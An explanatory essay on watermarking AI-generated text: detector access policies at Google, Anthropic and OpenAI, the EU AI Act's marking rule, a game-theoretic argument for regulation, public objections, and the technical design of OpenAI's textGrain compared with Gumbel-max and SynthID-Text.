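Milis and colleagues measured how much an open detector would help attackers. When attackers had no access to the detector, 70% of rephrased Gumbel-max texts escaped it. Giving them a plain yes or no raised that share to 81%, but forgery, or making human writing look as if the model had produced it, remained almost impossible. When attackers could see a score for every token, however, they forged the watermark in more than half of the texts they tried. A forger could use this to frame an innocent writer, so how much detail a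 detector reveals matters more than whether it is public.

One proposed defense against forgery splits the watermark between two keys. The company would publish a detector for one key and keep the other secret, and anyone who tampered with the public half would leave the two halves out of balance. The private check caught most crude forgeries. Forgers who could see the public scores and tried to keep the imbalance small still succeeded in up to 45% of attempts, so the method would be safer if the public detector gave only a yes or no.

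No major provider has gone that far for text. Google watermarks Gemini's text with SynthID-Text but heavily restricts who may check for the mark, which according to Aaronson made it of limited use to fellow academics. In August 2026 he understood that anyone would be able to check text for Claude's watermark. But as of December 3, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview for eligible organisations, including regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational organisations. Some businesses that must check their own Claude output can also use it. Anthropic takes requests through a form and plans to widen access over time.

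OpenAI offers its text watermark detector on narrower terms. Since October 5, 2026, researchers and expert organisations have been able to apply for access, and the company decides case by case. The tool reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark. Rijo quotes the company's reason for not making it public: "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". OpenAI does let anyone check images and audio for its marks, though.

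Restricted access makes things difficult for the accused as well as for teachers. Only the company with the key can run the test, so a student who disputes a result can't check it independently, and a writer can't find out in advance whether a polished essay will be flagged. A university may qualify for Anthropic's preview, but an individual teacher has no clear way to get access to any of the three detectors. Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule* on December 2, 2026, that Aaronson was "gratified" that the EU law had passed but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools.

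## Whether one company could watermark alone

A company that watermarks its text risks losing users who dislike the mark to rivals that have none, while most of the benefit goes to teachers, editors and readers who may never pay it anything. Every company might therefore prefer a market where everyone watermarks to one where nobody does, and still refuse to go first. Aaronson calls this a collective-action problem, and he hoped that a law would solve it.

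Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose that watermarking earns a company goodwill worth 1, and that a company which watermarks alone loses customers worth 3 to its rival. The company's gain or loss is then:

| | Rival watermarks | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Company watermarks | 1 | −2 |
| Company does not | 3 | 0 |

The company does better without a watermark, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so neither watermarks and both get 0, although each would get 1 if both watermarked. A fine of more than 2 for unmarked text would make watermarking the better choice in both columns.

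The argument for a law depends on where the unhappy users go. If they mostly gave up chatbots, or ran a free model on their own computers, the rival would gain little by not watermarking. If the 3 in the table were 0.5, each company would watermark as long as it trusted the other to do the same, so a credible promise would be enough without a law. OpenAI's 2023 survey doesn't show which case OpenAI was in, because the published result covers only a rival without a watermark.

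### Google's head start

Google was using SynthID-Text in Gemini by 2024, about two years before the EU began to require marking. SynthID-Text is related to Aaronson's scheme. It draws several candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities, then runs a knockout tournament among them that favours tokens with high scores computed with the key. Because it draws new candidates each time, the same prompt can still produce different answers.

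One large company could therefore watermark its text even if no other company did. But Google let very few people check for the mark, and a student loses nothing by using a watermarked chatbot if the teacher has no detector. OpenAI had been considering a release that would give teachers one. Google's experience is weak evidence about that plan, because users who want to hide their use of AI have more reason to avoid a watermarked chatbot when others can check for the mark.

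Google DeepMind also tested whether the watermark made answers worse. According to Anthropic, Google served a watermarked model to part of Gemini's live traffic and compared its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for the ordinary model. The differences across nearly 20 million responses were not statistically significant, according to Google DeepMind's 2024 paper in Nature. In a separate controlled study, people who compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality.

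Given a test of that size, a noticeable loss of quality is unlikely. But the test doesn't measure the resistance that OpenAI was worried about. Users rate individual answers, and someone who objects to their text being traceable has no reason to give a good answer a thumbs-down.

### A rule for everyone

Aaronson had hoped that California would require watermarks from AI models in general, but its law covered images, video and audio and exempted text. The law therefore didn't change companies' incentives to watermark text.

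Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, as well as audio, images and video, in a machine-readable way so that others can detect that a machine produced it. The rule has applied since August 2, 2026, with a transition period for systems launched earlier. The European Commission published a code of practice on June 10, 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), one part covers companies that provide generative AI, and another covers those that use it to publish deepfakes or text on matters of public interest. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but must obey the Act either way.

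Information Age's *Anthropic’s Claude to watermark AI-generated text* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that agreed to the EU's rules, which exempt very short text. In the table's terms, the Act penalizes unmarked text from all of them at once, at least in the EU.

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text. It chose a version of SynthID-Text, which it placed in a family of methods going back to Aaronson's 2022 proposal. The EU did not require marking text worldwide, but Anthropic did so because it said it did not yet have a "durable way to scope it by region". It has since extended the mark to some earlier models, and the mark also covers supported models accessed through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services. Coverage has small gaps. For example, text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 may not carry the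 mark reliably if a customer changes the temperature or certain other sampling settings.

No rule of this kind can be enforced on every model. A reader of Aaronson's blog pointed out that users can generate text without a watermark by running an open model on their own computers, at the cost of hardware and electricity. Another argued that the EU would have to enforce its rule on every system, from the most advanced to privately modified ones, and that this is impossible. This gap makes the rule less effective against people determined to avoid watermarks. It matters less for companies' fear of losing customers to each other, because a user who runs a model at home doesn't become a rival's customer.

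Requiring every company to watermark also doesn't give the public a shared detector. Each company has its own key and method, so, as 樊 explains, its detector recognises only text from its own models, and there is no timetable for a shared standard. A teacher checking an essay of unknown origin would have to try every company's detector. If five detectors each had a false positive rate of 1% and their errors were independent, a human-written essay would have almost a 5% chance of triggering at least one.

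### Gruber's complaint

Anthropic's announcement drew the kind of reaction OpenAI had feared. John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, a widely read blog about Apple, called the watermark an adulteration of Claude's text and a perversion of writing. He found it offensive that "anything other than my needs" should influence text generated for him. In a follow-up, he accepted that a watermark might change only the source of the randomness, and hoped that it did. But he thought this highly unlikely, because he did not see how the choice of words could carry a detectable signal without affecting their meaning.

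Aaronson replied that the original text Gruber was defending had never existed. Before the program picks an answer, there is only "a cloud of probabilities", and the program picks from it at random with or without a watermark. If "overcast" and "grey" fit a sentence equally well, for example, it has to use a random number to choose between them. Another reader added that AI companies almost certainly use pseudorandom numbers for ordinary sampling too, since these are faster and easier to produce at scale than truly random ones.

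Aaronson has the better argument about quality, and the Gemini ratings support him. Gruber's worry applies better to Kirchenbauer's green-list watermark, which does change the model's probabilities. One commenter noticed that an explanation Gruber had linked to demonstrated that type of watermark, which may have caused the confusion.

Gruber's other complaint, which is harder to answer with mathematics, is that the customer pays for the text but the watermark benefits other people. A commenter replied that AI companies already shape their models' answers for many purposes besides the customer's, through their choice of training data and their filters. That makes the watermark less unusual, but it gives a customer who resents it no reason to accept it, and that customer might leave even if every answer were as good as before.

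Some customers want a watermark. A reader at Claremont Graduate University told Aaronson that vLLM, a popular program for running language models, now offers the Gumbel-max watermark. The university plans to turn the watermark on for a model that students must use in their assignments, so that staff can check that the work came from that model.

None of this shows how many people would switch chatbots over a watermark. Neither Aaronson's post nor Anthropic's announcement gives figures for customers who left. Anthropic's decision to mark text worldwide makes the effect hard to measure, because it leaves no unmarked region for comparison. OpenAI's regional launch allows a better test, because the company can compare ChatGPT's use inside and outside the EU. But steady use in the EU would not show that a company can safely watermark alone, because OpenAI's main competitors there have to mark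 their text too.

### How textGrain differs from Aaronson's scheme

OpenAI did not use Aaronson's existing scheme when it needed to comply with the EU's rule. That scheme can give the same answer repeatedly, a problem OpenAI did not list among its objections in 2024. The design of textGrain addresses this by letting the key influence each choice of token without determining it.

Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's textGrain paper, gave 樊 a simplified example. Suppose the model is equally likely to end "The weather today is very" with "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over the keys, each word still has a 50% probability, so the watermark is distortion-free in the same sense as Aaronson's. But both words remain possible under any one key, so two answers to the same prompt would agree on this word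 58% of the time, compared with 50% without a watermark and 100% under Aaronson's rule.

In the example, the key changes an even choice between two words, which has one bit of entropy, into a 70–30 choice, which has about 0.88 bits. The key therefore removes about 12% of the entropy, whereas Aaronson's rule removes all of it. An operator of textGrain sets the largest fraction that the key may remove, which OpenAI calls an entropy budget, and the program adjusts each choice to stay within it.

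With a full vocabulary, the procedure has more steps, which Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee set out:

1. The key and the preceding tokens sort the vocabulary into blocks. They also fill a table with random-looking scores, with one row for each block and several columns.
2. The program selects one column and shifts probability towards the blocks that score highly in it. Averaged over the columns, each block must keep the probability that the model gave it, and the shift must stay within the entropy budget.
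3. The program draws a block using fresh randomness, then draws a token from that block in proportion to the model's probabilities.

The second step solves an optimal transport problem, a type of problem originally about how best to move resources between places. For each token in the text, the detector looks up the score of that token's block and converts it to a number Y between 0 and 1. It then adds up −ln(1 − Y) over all the tokens, which is Aaronson's scoring formula with Y in place of r.

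The extra variety reduces the evidence of a watermark. Sander and colleagues prove that no distortion-free watermark can provide more evidence per token than the entropy it removes. In the weather example, that limit is about an eighth of what it would be if the key determined the choice.

Heavy editing also makes the watermark harder to detect. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee use p for how heavy the editing is and q for how predictable the text is. Basic textGrain is detectable only up to p + q = 1/2, while Gumbel-max is detectable up to 2p + q = 1.

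This loss comes from the fixed number of columns in textGrain's table, not from the entropy budget. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee rule out the budget with a simple alternative that follows the Gumbel-max choice some of the time and otherwise draws at random. It removes the same amount of entropy as textGrain, yet a detector can find it in some texts where textGrain's mark is undetectable. One such case is unedited but extremely predictable text, with p = 0 and q = 2/3. Ignoring constant factors, the model would depart from its most likely token only about 20 times in 10,000. If the number of columns grows with the length of the text, detection can become easier, but only with a more elaborate detector than one that adds up scores.

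These boundaries describe what happens as texts become very long, and they matter most for heavily edited or predictable writing. For ordinary unedited answers, current methods differ little. Sander and colleagues compared several watermarks on 200-token answers from one open model, adjusting the settings so that the answers were equally varied and the false positive rate was one in a thousand. The detectors caught 89% of texts marked with textGrain, 89% of those marked with SynthID-Text and 91% of those marked with TextSeal2, Meta's own method.

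The gap widened under speculative decoding, a common way to save time in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. Detection fell to 67% for textGrain but only to 89% for TextSeal2. OpenAI's own method for speculative decoding brought textGrain back up to 84%, but produced about 5% fewer tokens in each round.

Companies that once hesitated to watermark at all are now publishing competing methods. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published by the French AI company Mistral on December 2, 2026, presents another method based on Gumbel-max, which restores variety by choosing a hidden set of keys at random for each request. Mistral reports detecting 91–95% of 256-token answers, ahead of textGrain, SynthID-Text and TextSeal2. According to Rijo, OpenAI wrote that textGrain matched or beat the other approaches it had tested. Each company's tests favour its own method,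 so the ranking is uncertain.

### What OpenAI's rollout suggests

In August 2026, before it announced textGrain, OpenAI told ChatGPT users that it planned to extend its provenance marks to text, but according to Information Age it did not explain how or when. Rijo reports that on October 5 OpenAI said it would add the watermark to eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU "over the coming weeks", on both free and paid plans. OpenAI did not define which text was eligible. Businesses anywhere that use OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) could turn the watermark on for selected models, but it would be off by default.

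OpenAI set no date for finishing the rollout. Sander and colleagues list textGrain among watermarks in use at scale but don't say how many users it reaches. It is unclear how much of ChatGPT's text in the EU carried the mark by early December 2026.

The plan fits the old commercial worry. OpenAI made the watermark a default only where the law gave it and its competitors a reason to act together, and left the decision to its business customers elsewhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* notes that the EU's rules also reach businesses that use these tools, so some of them may need the option whether or not they like it. A business outside the EU that expects its users to object can leave the watermark off.

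OpenAI instead said that a regional launch would give it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback", and that views about the benefits of text watermarks are still developing. That is a reasonable argument for starting small, given how poorly textGrain survives editing. Anthropic marked text everywhere partly because it had no lasting way to separate regions, so its wider launch doesn't prove that it was less worried about losing customers.

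The market has changed, however, since OpenAI surveyed its users in 2023. Google and Anthropic now watermark text outside the EU, so OpenAI would not be going first if it made textGrain a worldwide default. If it held back only because it feared being alone, it should now be less reluctant. It may still expect to win customers from rivals that watermark, as in the top-left and bottom-left cells of the table, where a company earns more by not watermarking. Or it may doubt that the watermark is reliable enough to justify the trouble it could cause. If use of ChatGPT in the EU holds steady and OpenAI still keeps the watermark off elsewhere, fear of going first won't be enough to explain the choice.
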